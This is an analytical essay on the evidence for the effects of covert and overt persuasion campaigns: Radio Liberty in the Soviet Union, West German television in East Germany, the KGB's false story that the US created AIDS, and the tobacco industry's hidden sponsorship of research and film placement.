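This is much better evidence than the traveller interviews, because voters had no control over the ionospheric conditions that affected radio reception. But, as in the Dresden study, the districts have to be otherwise comparable. Ionospheric conditions change with latitude, and so do climate, industry and settlement, any of which might affect how a district votes. Placebo tests are a sensible check, though they can't rule out every difference.

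Statistical significance also doesn't show how large an effect is. Russia's 1999 parliamentary election gives a sense of what broadcasting can do in the same country. About three-quarters of the population could receive the only national television channel independent of the government. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) found that the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. These figures shouldn't be applied to Radio Liberty, because a domestic television channel in the last weeks of a campaign is a much stronger influence than a foreign shortwave station.

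The extra votes Garcia-Arenas found might reflect decades of slowly changing beliefs or what voters had recently heard about the candidates, and a vote on a single day can't distinguish the two. Radio Liberty had been broadcasting for 38 years by 1991, but without jamming for only about two and a half.

Gagliarducci and colleagues used a similar method to study BBC broadcasts to wartime Italy under Nazi and fascist rule, relying on monthly changes in sunspots, which affected reception. Better reception led to considerably more resistance violence. But the BBC seems to have helped people who already opposed the regime to coordinate, and it had no lasting role in motivating the population. If Radio Liberty worked the same way, the Yeltsin result would show that news can help people act on what they already want when they get an opportunity, but it would be weak evidence about slow cultural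 change.

### The television that made East Germans more content

Kern and Hainmueller compared the Dresden district with parts of East Germany that had better access to West German television. They found that West German television raised young people's support for the communist regime, contrary to what believers in Western broadcasting would predict.

They considered two explanations. The first was that West German programmes showed unemployment, crime and drug abuse, so viewers might have decided that capitalism was worse than they had imagined. If so, watching should have made them feel less attached to West Germany. The estimated drop in attachment was about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, which was not quite statistically significant. The second explanation, escapism, had stronger evidence. The rise in viewers' satisfaction with their leisure options was more than twice as large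 as the drop in attachment, and highly significant. East Germans who were asked how their own television should change wanted more entertainment and less politics.

Some of the programmes were political. Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2017), in *Die Prägung politischer Einstellungen durch das Fernsehen*, point to *Kennzeichen D* and *Kontraste*, which gave viewers an uncensored look at East German politics and the economy. Kern and Hainmueller accept that such programmes may have undermined support for the regime, but their estimate is a net effect, and the effect of the entertainment apparently outweighed that of the political programmes.

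An obvious weakness of this evidence is that people in a dictatorship may not answer surveys truthfully. The East German institute that ran this survey tried to reassure people by handing out unmarked questionnaires in groups and collecting them in a sealed urn. Some respondents probably still gave safe answers, but that would bias the comparison only if people in Dresden were more or less cautious than people elsewhere. The result also appeared in a 1984 survey, and again when Kern and Hainmueller replaced the Dresden respondents with 167 people from Greifswald, which also had poor reception but was at the other end of the country.

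They then looked at applications for exit visas to move to the West. East Germans who applied risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted, so an application was a serious sign of discontent. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average of 7.45 for the eight districts in the sample. But East Berlin, where reception was excellent, had the second-highest rate, at 11.8, which weakens the comparison. The pattern within the Dresden district is more convincing. From 1985 to 1988, counties with no reception averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. However, this comparison covered only 16 counties, of which three had full reception.

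Archival records show that the East German regime treated West German television as a serious threat in the 1960s, when party youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. But in the 1980s, when residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials asked the authorities to leave it alone. They reported that people were "much more content" and that every application for an exit visa had been withdrawn. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes. The leadership apparently even considered building relay stations to carry West German television to Dresden.

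The mayor of Weissenberg had good reason to exaggerate, since removing the dish would have infuriated the whole town. But the change of policy seems to weaken Parta's argument from Soviet jamming, because East Germany's leaders had also spent years fighting a broadcaster they feared, and they seem to have been wrong to fear it.

Some of the discontent around Dresden may have come from resentment at being left out, since nearly everyone else in East Germany could watch Western television, and people in the areas with poor reception complained bitterly that they could not. In that case, the study partly measures that resentment and overstates how much Western television would have pacified a country where nobody had ever had it. The leisure result is consistent with both explanations.

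### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different things, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Radio Liberty offered news and politics to people willing to search for a crackly signal. West German television offered films and game shows as well as news, and 65 per cent of respondents in the districts with reception watched it every day. People use foreign media for their own purposes, which for most East Germans meant entertainment.

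The circumstances also differed. Kern and Hainmueller's East German respondents answered questions between November 1988 and February 1989, when the regime looked secure and there was nobody else to support. Russians in 1991 could vote for a real alternative while the Soviet Union was collapsing. Information that people cannot act on in the first situation could easily change votes in the second. The East German sample was also young, with an average age of 23, while the Russian study covered the whole electorate.

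Political content may well undermine dictatorships while entertainment props them up, but the comparison can't establish this, because the country, medium, date and outcome all changed along with the content. Measured shifts in attitudes may also be a poor guide to events. The Berlin Wall opened nine months after the East German survey ended, so if television had increased young East Germans' support for the regime, the increase was not enough to save it.

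### What secrecy added

Garcia-Arenas's result concerns broadcasts whose sponsor was publicly known. Knowing who funded Radio Liberty did not stop Yeltsin, at least, from supporting it. On 27 August 1991 he issued a decree that let the station open a permanent Moscow bureau. The preamble, which the Hoover Institution reprints, praised the station's objectivity in the same sentence that described it as financed by the US Congress.

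No data exist for comparing the covert years with the open ones, because Radio Liberty's researchers didn't produce reliable audience estimates until the 1970s, when the CIA's role became public. The audience grew through the 1980s under open funding, which suggests that secrecy wasn't essential to attracting listeners. But jamming and the political climate were also changing, so the growth doesn't show that disclosure was harmless.

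Secrecy served a different purpose for the books. Readers of a smuggled *1984* knew it was forbidden and could judge Orwell for themselves, but they didn't know that an intelligence agency had paid for it. Hiding this probably did more to keep the supply open than to make Orwell persuasive, since publishers and travellers would have been much warier of carrying books for the CIA. It also gave readers some protection, because being caught with a banned novel was less dangerous than being caught with one known to come from American intelligence.

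## The Soviet story that the United States created AIDS

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main security service, spread a story that American military scientists had created HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. The story was false, because HIV descends from viruses of African apes and monkeys. The KGB hid its role in spreading it. Western radio and the smuggled books had also hidden who paid for them, but their material was mostly accurate. The KGB's story reached newspapers around the world, and versions of it still circulate. It is much harder to establish how many of the people who believed it would have believed something similar without the KGB.

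### From a letter in New Delhi to the CBS Evening News

The story first appeared in print in July 1983 in *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi that the KGB had reputedly set up to spread disinformation. An anonymous letter-writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that experts at Fort Detrick, a US Army research centre in Maryland, had developed AIDS as a biological weapon. The writer said the Americans would test it next in Pakistan, and that it might spread from there to India. The historian Thomas Rid, quoted in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*, estimates that the letter was about 20 per cent forgery and 80 per cent fact.

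The AIDS letter made little impression, though the KGB had reason to expect a reaction. In 1982 a Soviet journal had accused an American-run laboratory in Lahore of breeding disease-carrying mosquitoes, and the uproar forced the laboratory's director to leave Pakistan. Geissler and Sprinkle, in *Disinformation squared*, their long 2013 study of the AIDS story, describe how hard the letter was to find later. In 1986 a reporter for London's *Sunday Telegraph* wrote that *Patriot* had never published it. The US embassy in New Delhi eventually obtained a copy with the date handwritten on it.

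The earliest conclusive archival evidence of a KGB campaign is a telegram sent two years later, on 7 September 1985. In it, the KGB told its Bulgarian colleagues that it wanted people abroad to believe that AIDS came from "secret experiments with a new type of biological weapon" that had gone out of control. It asked for their help and cited "facts" from the Indian press, apparently meaning the *Patriot* letter. The historian Christopher Nehring found the telegram in the files of Bulgaria's communist-era security service, and the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, which he wrote with fellow historian Douglas Selvage, prints extracts.

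On 30 October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published an article that also cited the letter. In December it ran an interview in which a Soviet virologist said the virus might be partly artificial, but couldn't say how anyone had made it.

Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, argued that scientists at Fort Detrick had spliced a sheep virus together with a human one and tested the result on prisoners, who had volunteered in exchange for their freedom. In his account, the prisoners seemed healthy when they were released because the disease takes years to appear, and some of them then infected gay men in New York. Segal's main argument was that two viruses could not combine in nature. But biologists had known since 1946 that they can, and blood and tissue samples from before genetic engineering existed showed traces of HIV. Even the head of a leading virology institute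 in Moscow said in 1985 that AIDS seemed to have come from monkeys in central Africa.

Segal wrote up the theory with his wife, Lilli, a fellow scientist who had survived Auschwitz. Josef Mengele had experimented on prisoners there, so she had seen that scientists working for a government could commit terrible crimes. In August and September 1986, delegates and journalists at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare, Zimbabwe, received the Segals' study in a brochure entitled "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA". Many Africans felt that Western scientists were blaming them for the epidemic, and the Segals blamed the United States instead. Newspapers in Africa, India and elsewhere reported the theory within weeks.

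Western media soon reported the story too. Britain's *Sunday Express* ran an interview with Segal that October. In the United States, the *CBS Evening News* briefly reported the Soviet accusations on 30 March 1987 without a rebuttal. Rid counted more than 40 articles on the subject worldwide in the first three months of that year.

The campaign was only partly covert by then. The *Patriot* letter had a false author, but *Literaturnaya Gazeta* and Moscow Radio were openly Soviet. CBS presented the story as a Soviet claim, so its viewers, probably the story's largest American audience, were told where it came from. Secrecy probably mattered more in countries where people read the story in a local newspaper or saw it attributed to an apparently independent scientist.

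### Exposure and retreat

The US government set up an interagency Active Measures Working Group in 1981 to expose Soviet disinformation, and the group gave the AIDS story special attention. On 23 October 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz challenged Mikhail Gorbachev about the story in person. A week later *Izvestiya*, a major Soviet newspaper, published an article by two Soviet scientists who denied that AIDS was man-made. In an interview with The MIT Press Reader, *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, Selvage credits much of the Soviet retreat to persistent American exposure of the campaign. Moscow also had its own reason to retreat, because AIDS was spreading in the Soviet Union and doctors there needed accurate information.

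The Soviet bloc's intelligence services did not drop the story completely. In 1989, East German officers were still trying to interest the Bulgarians in it. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's intelligence service disclosed the KGB's role.

Exposure damaged the AIDS story less than it had damaged the Congress for Cultural Freedom. The story didn't depend on any organisation's reputation, and people could keep repeating it without knowing that Moscow had disowned it. Russian state media later revived it. In 2014 they claimed that the United States and its allies had engineered the Ebola virus, and in 2018 the French service of Sputnik, a state news outlet, cited Segal's theory again.

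### How many Americans believed it

Surveys of Americans show that belief in a man-made virus was common, especially among Black Americans, but few of the surveys used the same question. *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (Goertzel, 1994) reports a 1992 telephone survey of 348 people in southwestern New Jersey. About 15 per cent thought it definitely or probably true that "the AIDS virus was created deliberately in a government laboratory". The sample was small and local, so it is at best a rough guide to what Americans in general believed.

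For *Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention Among African Americans?* (2005), Bogart and Thorburn surveyed a national sample of 500 African Americans aged 15 to 44 by telephone. About 48 per cent agreed that "HIV is a manmade virus", 27 per cent that "AIDS was produced in a government laboratory", and 12 per cent that the CIA had created and spread it.

*Medical Conspiracy Theories and Health Behaviors in the United States* (Oliver and Wood, 2014) reports that 12 per cent of 1,351 American adults surveyed agreed with a more elaborate claim, that the CIA had deliberately infected large numbers of African Americans with HIV under cover of a hepatitis vaccination programme.

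These statements match the KGB's story to very different degrees. The one about a government laboratory is fairly close to the KGB's version, in which the Pentagon created the virus as a weapon and lost control of it. The one about hepatitis vaccines is much closer to a theory promoted by Robert Strecker, a Californian doctor who claimed that American health agencies had put the virus into a trial vaccine given to gay men. Someone who agreed with the vaccine statement might never have come across anything the KGB wrote. None of the statements mentioned Fort Detrick, the detail that would have linked a belief most closely to the Soviet campaign.

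### What the KGB added to an existing rumour

In 1983, some gay Americans were already accusing the federal government of creating the virus. They had lived through decades of discrimination, their friends were dying, and the Reagan administration was slow to respond. Similar suspicions spread among Black Americans as it became clear that AIDS was hitting them especially hard. They knew their government had abused Black patients before. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed the progress of syphilis in Black sharecroppers and withheld effective treatment, even after penicillin was known to work.

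Europeans had theories too. In November 1984 a West German molecular biologist, writing under a pseudonym, suggested that the virus might have come from careless laboratory research. Two months later a Green politician raised the same possibility in the West German parliament. Geissler and Sprinkle think the idea probably occurred to many people independently, and that one of these early versions may have reached the KGB before the *Patriot* letter appeared. They point out that publication dates can't show who thought of it first.

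Selvage also accepts that the KGB picked up an existing rumour. The KGB added the claim that the virus was made at Fort Detrick, and spread that version internationally. Selvage and Nehring suggest using the name as a tracer, because a conspiracy theory that mentions Fort Detrick probably owes something to the KGB, at least indirectly. This is a clever but imperfect method, because Fort Detrick had a real history of biological weapons research, and someone looking for a culprit could have found it without help. Even a reliable tracer would show only which version people had heard. Someone who already believed that the government had made AIDS could pick up the name from a Soviet-inspired article without changing their mind about anything important.

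Soviet propaganda and Western theorists also influenced each other, which makes it even harder to isolate the KGB's effect. John Seale, a London specialist in sexually transmitted diseases, wrote in August 1985 that the virus had probably crossed to humans from a green monkey. By December he was saying it might be a manufactured weapon, and Moscow Radio promptly broadcast this as support for the Soviet case. Seale later wrote in a medical journal that the two *Literaturnaya Gazeta* articles had prompted serious consideration of the idea. This is unusually good evidence of persuasion, since the person persuaded named the source. But Seale went on to suggest that the virus might equally have come from a Soviet laboratory, which was not quite the result Moscow wanted.

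Selvage judges that the operation was even more effective than the KGB and its East German partners had expected. This seems right about how far the story spread. The KGB told the Bulgarians in 1987 that it had managed "to widely disseminate this version", and was pleased that foreign journalists were repeating the story without prompting. But this does not show that readers believed the story, let alone that they believed it because of the campaign. The story spread to so many countries that no obvious comparison group remained, and the disease was so new that nobody had surveyed opinion before the rumours began.

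The KGB almost certainly made the rumour more specific and brought it to a far larger international audience. In Africa and India, where it put much of its effort, it may also have introduced the idea to many people who would not otherwise have heard it. In the United States, where most of the polling comes from, the case for a large effect on belief is weaker, because the suspicion already existed and had other sources.

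### How the Stasi became the mastermind

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, took part in the campaign under the codename "Denver". After German reunification, some writers said the Stasi had played a much bigger role. In 1992 two former Stasi officers, Günter Bohnsack and Herbert Brehmer, published a book describing the AIDS story as a joint operation with the KGB. Geissler, a German molecular biologist, and Sprinkle, an American public policy scholar, checked such claims and found that the Stasi had taken credit for successes it had not achieved, and in one case had mistaken a fiasco for a triumph. They call the resulting legend "disinformation squared", or disinformation about disinformation.

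Bohnsack and Brehmer's book did not mention the *Patriot* letter or the *Literaturnaya Gazeta* articles, a strange gap for an insider account. Bohnsack also said that the codename was "Infektion". Selvage and Nehring, who disagree with Geissler and Sprinkle about much else, found no such name in the East German or Bulgarian files on AIDS, and note that Bohnsack's office was not directly involved. The name still became the title of an influential article in the CIA's journal, Boghardt (2009), subtitled *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, and of a series of *New York Times* videos.

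Serving officers had reason to exaggerate because they wanted to impress their allies, much as the contractors behind today's influence operations want to impress their clients. Geissler and Sprinkle suggest a reason why outsiders believed them. Many East Germans had informed on neighbours and colleagues, and after reunification these informants were easier to excuse if everyone agreed that the Stasi had been irresistible.

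The main dispute is about Segal. Selvage and Nehring have some evidence that the Stasi was involved with the theory:

- In September 1986 its disinformation department promised the Bulgarians a "scientific study" of the origins of AIDS, which was clearly the Segals' work.
- The department's deputy head hinted that the Stasi had helped to photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure, and claimed that it had steered Segal towards the subject.
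- Another Stasi unit registered one or both of the Segals as "contact persons", a category that didn't require them to know whom they were dealing with, and gave Jakob Segal at least one piece of advice about the study.
- In its 1987 telegram, the KGB said that it had been running the campaign with East German help since 1985.

Segal always denied that either service had prompted him. Geissler and Sprinkle examined the Segals' private papers and the Stasi's archive, and concluded that Segal was an eccentric who believed the theory. He had a long record of rejecting mainstream science, and once told a journalist that it was no problem if seven Nobel laureates disagreed. Geissler and Sprinkle found no Stasi document that mentioned the story before 1986, by which time it had appeared in print around the world. They couldn't rule out that the KGB had influenced Segal directly, but found no evidence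 that it had.

Selvage and Nehring challenged this account in a 2014 book. Geissler and Sprinkle went back to the archives and to living witnesses, and stood by their account in *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* (2019). They concluded that three officers in one section had tried to promote the story, but that their efforts were "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential". Other officers worried that Segal's claims would embarrass East Germany, which wanted the world to take its science seriously. Geissler and Sprinkle also report that in 2017 a German appeal court found their 2013 analysis persuasive. The case was a defamation suit by a filmmaker whose documentary about AIDS was partly financed by the Stasi, according to Selvage and Nehring's book.

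Neither side can prove its case completely, because the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch lost or destroyed about 90 per cent of its files in 1989 and 1990, including the one on Denver. Selvage and Nehring therefore rely heavily on what Stasi officers told the Bulgarians about their own work, and Geissler and Sprinkle have good reason to distrust such accounts. The KGB's telegram is better evidence, since the KGB had less to gain from praising the Stasi, and the telegram makes "inconsequential" look too strong. But it doesn't show that anyone directed Segal, and Selvage and Nehring leave open whether, and how much, the Stasi influenced his research.

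If Segal acted independently, the KGB was responsible for less of the effect than the usual story implies. Segal was the theory's most persuasive advocate and would presumably have promoted it anyway, but it might have reached far fewer people without Soviet-bloc help.

### South Africa and the count of the dead

The story may also have harmed people's health. The South African scholar Nicoli Nattrass, whom Selvage and Nehring quote, reports that in the United States and South Africa, people who hold AIDS conspiracy beliefs are more likely to have risky sex and avoid HIV tests, and less likely to keep taking their medication. The beliefs could well cause the behaviour, since a person who thinks doctors are lying about a virus has little reason to follow their advice. But a general distrust of doctors, which many people had before they heard any theory about Fort Detrick, could cause both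 the beliefs and the behaviour.

The most serious accusation concerns Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008. Mbeki and his health minister rejected mainstream AIDS science and promoted unproven remedies, and the government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs, which suppress HIV. Selvage cites an estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) puts the loss at more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005. It compares the number of people who received the drugs with the number a feasible programme could have reached.

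That calculation estimates how many deaths the delay caused, but it doesn't explain why the government delayed. According to Selvage, Mbeki and the health minister had picked up various conspiracy theories from the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick. Blaming the KGB for the deaths would require evidence that this particular theory changed the policy. Mbeki is better known for doubting that HIV causes AIDS, an idea that came largely from dissident scientists in the West. That doubt is hard to reconcile with a story in which the Pentagon built HIV as a deadly weapon, and it is a much more direct reason to withhold drugs that attack the virus. The Soviet story may have added to Mbeki's distrust of Western medicine, but there is no sound basis for assigning the KGB any particular share of the deaths.

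## The tobacco industry's hidden sponsorship of science and film

For more than 40 years the largest American cigarette companies worked together to keep the public unsure whether smoking caused disease. They did much of this openly, in advertisements and through a trade association. They also set up research bodies that looked independent, paid scientists who did not disclose the money, and paid to have cigarettes shown in films.

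The tobacco companies' campaign is better documented than the KGB's AIDS story, for which historians have to rely on a few surviving telegrams and the claims of retired officers. Lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, which are very good evidence of what they did. Pollsters have also asked Americans about smoking and lung cancer since January 1954, the month the campaign went public. The campaign's effect is harder to judge, because public opinion was moving against the companies for most of that time.

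### An agreement among rivals

In 1950 two leading medical journals published studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and by 1953 many smokers were worried. That December the presidents of five companies, including Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, met to plan a joint response and hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it. By funding research, they could amplify the scientists who doubted the link.

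The companies also agreed not to compete on safety. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a federal appeals court ruling on the campaign, quotes a planning memo under which no company would claim that a filter or a longer butt made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for objective research. For the next four decades they maintained that the link between smoking and cancer was an open question. Yet they had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke by the time the advertisement ran, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, which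 quotes the trial court's findings.

Internal documents show what the companies hoped to gain. A senior Philip Morris executive explained that doubt would give smokers "a psychological crutch" and a reason to carry on. In a 1972 memo reproduced by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described the industry's approach over the previous 20 years as "a holding strategy" of creating doubt about the charge that smoking harms health without actually denying it. The phrase suggests that the industry was trying to delay losing the argument rather than win it.

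### From a hidden purpose to a hidden sponsor

In 1954 the tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. The original name made it obvious who was paying. The companies told the public that the committee would find out whether smoking caused lung cancer, but Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that internal documents show the aim was to convince people that nobody had proved the hazards of smoking.

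The council had a board of respected scientists, but the board did not review everything the council funded. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", some of which the lawyers also helped design. Ernest Pepples, a lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1978 that these projects helped find scientists who might testify in lawsuits or before legislators.

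When the argument moved to secondhand smoke, the companies also began to hide their sponsorship. In 1988 three of them founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose name did not mention tobacco. From 1989 to 1993 it gave $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects, 70 per cent of which studied pollutants other than secondhand smoke. It gave another $4 million to projects chosen by its directors, who were tobacco executives, and nearly two-thirds of those concerned secondhand smoke. Bero thinks the peer-reviewed projects gave the centre credibility and drew attention away from tobacco. Witnesses cited one of the centre's studies to argue that well-ventilated offices did not need smoking restrictions. A congressional subcommittee later found altered and fabricated data in that study.

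The industry also recruited individual scientists. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a research laboratory in Germany and hired a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, to coordinate its work. Executives in the United States decided which results to publish, and withheld studies suggesting that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. In 2004 a University of Geneva commission concluded that Rylander had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry when testifying as an expert and organising conferences.

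Some disclosures were true but left out the most important facts. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer. Tobacco companies responded by funding their own Japanese study, which an American law firm managed. Peter Lee, an industry consultant, published the results in 1995 as sole author. His article acknowledged tobacco company funding but not the law firm's role. Eiji Yano, one of the study's original Japanese investigators, later reported that Lee's analysis had excluded data that did not support its conclusion. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, had already criticised Lee's book on the subject for not revealing that he consulted for the industry.

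### What the 2006 judgment established

In 1999 the US government sued the companies under a law against racketeering, meaning organised and repeated crime. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Kessler found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers (*U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, 2006). They had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they controlled nicotine levels to keep people addicted, and that they marketed to young people. They had also presented "light" cigarettes as less harmful and suppressed research and documents.

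The government failed to prove one of its claims, that the companies had deliberately held back safer designs. The companies had argued that their 1954 promise to fund research was sincere and that they had kept it. On appeal they challenged the judge's legal conclusions but not the findings of fact, and the appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009.

This is much better evidence of deception than exists for any of the earlier campaigns, but it doesn't show whether the deception worked. To prove this kind of fraud, the government had to show that the companies intended to deceive people, not that anyone believed them. None of the findings concerned films.

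### The reviews that found no harm

The clearest measured effect is on the scientific literature. In 1998 Lisa Bero and Deborah Barnes analysed 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Officials and doctors often read reviews instead of the original studies. Barnes and Bero recorded each article's conclusion, quality, topic and year, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Only the industry ties predicted whether a review concluded that passive smoking was harmless.

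Bero describes the association as a factor of about 90. This is a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than the ratio of the underlying percentages. For example, suppose 95 per cent of industry-linked reviews and 17 per cent of other reviews found no harm. The odds would be 19 to 1 and about 0.2 to 1, a ratio of over 90, but the conclusion would be only between five and six times as common in the industry-linked group. The association is very strong by either measure.

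It is less clear that the money changed anyone's conclusions. The industry may have picked scientists who already doubted that secondhand smoke was dangerous, much as the CIA funded writers who were already anti-communist. Either way, the money helped one side publish more than it otherwise would have, so readers would have seen a lopsided literature.

The industry was particularly active at symposia, scientific meetings whose papers are often published without peer review. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from symposia on passive smoking with 100 articles from scientific journals. They found that 46 per cent of the symposium articles agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20 per cent of the journal articles, and that 22 per cent disclosed their funding, compared with 60 per cent. Industry representatives cited symposium papers to regulators as if they had been peer reviewed.

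These studies measure what scientists published, not whether regulators or the public believed it. In 1986, when the campaign was well under way, the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease.

### Cigarettes on screen

Tobacco companies were working with Hollywood long before the cancer scare. *Signed, sealed and delivered* (Lum, Polansky and colleagues, 2008) traces their deals with studios and stars between 1927 and 1951, using contracts from industry archives. These deals put film stars in cigarette advertisements, which were openly promotional, unlike paid placement inside a film.

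*Impact of Smoking and Vaping in Films on Smoking and Vaping Uptake*, a review, combines 11 studies that followed a total of 28,554 adolescents to test whether those who see more smoking in films are more likely to take it up. Adolescents with higher exposure were 1.39 times as likely to start smoking, with a margin of error from 1.21 to 1.60. If 10 in 100 adolescents with low exposure took up smoking, about 14 in 100 with high exposure would.

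The same review found a ratio of 1.93 in nine studies that surveyed adolescents only once. Part of the difference may arise because adolescents who already smoke choose different films. Following adolescents over time deals with that problem, but doesn't rule out every other explanation. Adolescents who see many films meant for adults may have more permissive parents, and other adult material in those films might encourage risky behaviour. Under the grades of evidence used for the earlier campaigns, this is still correlational evidence, though from careful studies.

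The results of individual studies vary widely. *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation* cites an early American study in which the most exposed adolescents were 2.7 times as likely to start smoking as the least exposed. The researchers attributed 52 per cent of all smoking uptake in the group to films, which is right only if the whole association is causal. A more recent study of 33,676 pupils in southern India, *Prospective study of exposure to smoking imagery in films*, found a much weaker link. It also measured only whether pupils had become more open to smoking, not whether they had started.

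Even if films cause adolescents to smoke, the industry is responsible only for the on-screen smoking it paid for, and nobody seems to have established how much that was. The best clue is what happened after the 1998 settlement between the companies and 46 states, which limited paid placement. Morgenstern, Stoolmiller and colleagues (2016), in *Did limits on payments for tobacco placements in US movies*, found smoking in 79 per cent of hit films in 1999. A separate count of 137 top-grossing films from 2010 found tobacco in 45 per cent. Unless the companies were still paying in secret, directors evidently put cigarettes in many films without being paid to. The end of payments might have contributed to the fall, but smoking was also becoming less common and less acceptable in real life.

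Filmmakers also had an obvious reason to show smoking, since many people smoked. *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking* cites an analysis of 447 films from the 1990s in which smoking was about as common as among Americans generally (23.2 per cent against 24.8 per cent). Payments are therefore unlikely to have added many smokers to films, although smoking was more common in films rated for adults than in real life.

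A payment could still have influenced films that nobody paid for. Lum and colleagues note that people who oppose removing smoking from films often appeal to the artistry of the Hollywood classics, which date from the years when studios had deals with cigarette companies. If the deals helped to make smoking look glamorous, later directors may have copied the look without being paid. A covert sponsor might want this kind of slow cultural effect, but it would be very hard to measure.

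### What Americans believed about lung cancer

Gallup has asked Americans since 1954 whether they think smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer. Some of the results, collected in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018), appear below.

| Gallup poll | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39% |
| June–July 1957 | 50% |
| July 1958 | 44% |
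| June 1959 | 55% |
| June 1962 | 47% |
| July 1963 | 53% |
| March 1964 | 62% |
| July 1969 | 67% |
| August 1977 | 81% |
| July 1990 | 94% |
| September 1999 | 92% |

The industry did not persuade Americans that cigarettes were safe. As early as January 1954, 70 per cent told Gallup that smoking was harmful. It also failed to persuade them that secondhand smoke was safe. In the Tobacco Institute's own polls, the share who thought smoking was hazardous to non-smokers rose from 46 per cent in 1974 to 68 per cent in 1984.

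Smoking itself took much longer to change. In *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, a summary of Gallup's data, Blizzard reports that the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40 and 45 per cent from 1944 to 1972. It then fell from 43 per cent in 1972 to an average of 28 per cent in 1989.

### How much time did the campaign buy?

Since belief moved against the industry, the campaign can at most have slowed the change. Its effect is how much sooner a similar change would have happened without it. A comparison of opinion before and after the campaign would miss this delay and suggest that the campaign had failed. A survey taken once nearly everyone accepted the link would also miss it, because by then opinion would have been the same with or without the campaign.

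The Gallup series contains one possible sign of delay. Belief rose by 11 points between January 1954 and the summer of 1957, then barely moved for six years. If it had kept rising at the earlier pace of about 3 points a year, it would have reached 62 per cent in early 1961, three years before it did.

This estimate is very fragile. Gallup asked the question again in late 1957, when only 47 per cent said yes. If the early pace is measured to that poll, it was about 2 points a year. At that rate, belief would not have reached 62 per cent until 1965, which implies no delay. The two 1957 polls differ by only 3 points, which could be chance. The campaign was also running throughout the years used to calculate the "normal" pace.

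The pause after 1957 may also have happened because many people were waiting for scientists to agree. Kessler found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 provided one, and belief was 9 points higher in March 1964 than in July 1963. The industry may have delayed the consensus by funding doubters, but the polls cannot show whether it did.

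Canada is an imperfect comparison group, because Canadians saw much of the same media as Americans and so the campaign would have reached them too. Belief was almost the same in the two countries in 1954 and 1963, but by 1971 it was 58 per cent in Canada and 71 per cent in the United States. If the campaign had worked best in the United States, belief should have been lower there.

Landman and Glantz (2009) report that tactics designed by Philip Morris, which the company called "sand in the gears", delayed the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of secondhand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. These were political and administrative tactics, so the delay is little evidence of how well hidden sponsorship of science worked. Bero adds that the industry sent in so many comments that they probably delayed the report, but that some were valid and the agency improved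 the report in response. About 80 per cent of Americans already thought secondhand smoke was harmful by 1987, five years before the assessment came out.

Even a short delay in the decline of smoking could have done enormous harm. Between 1972 and 1989 the smoking rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points a year. If that decline had started a year earlier, nearly one in a hundred adults, or more than a million people, would have been non-smokers instead of smokers at any point during it. But doubts about the link to cancer probably weren't what kept the rate up. By 1969 two-thirds of Americans accepted the link, and over 40 per cent still smoked. Nicotine is addictive, and the companies designed their cigarettes to keep people addicted.

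### What secrecy added to open advertising

The companies spent far more on open persuasion than on hidden persuasion. On top of their advertising spending, they paid more than $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, which openly spoke for the industry. The council's special projects and the projects chosen by the indoor air centre's directors together cost less than $20 million, though the companies made other hidden payments too.

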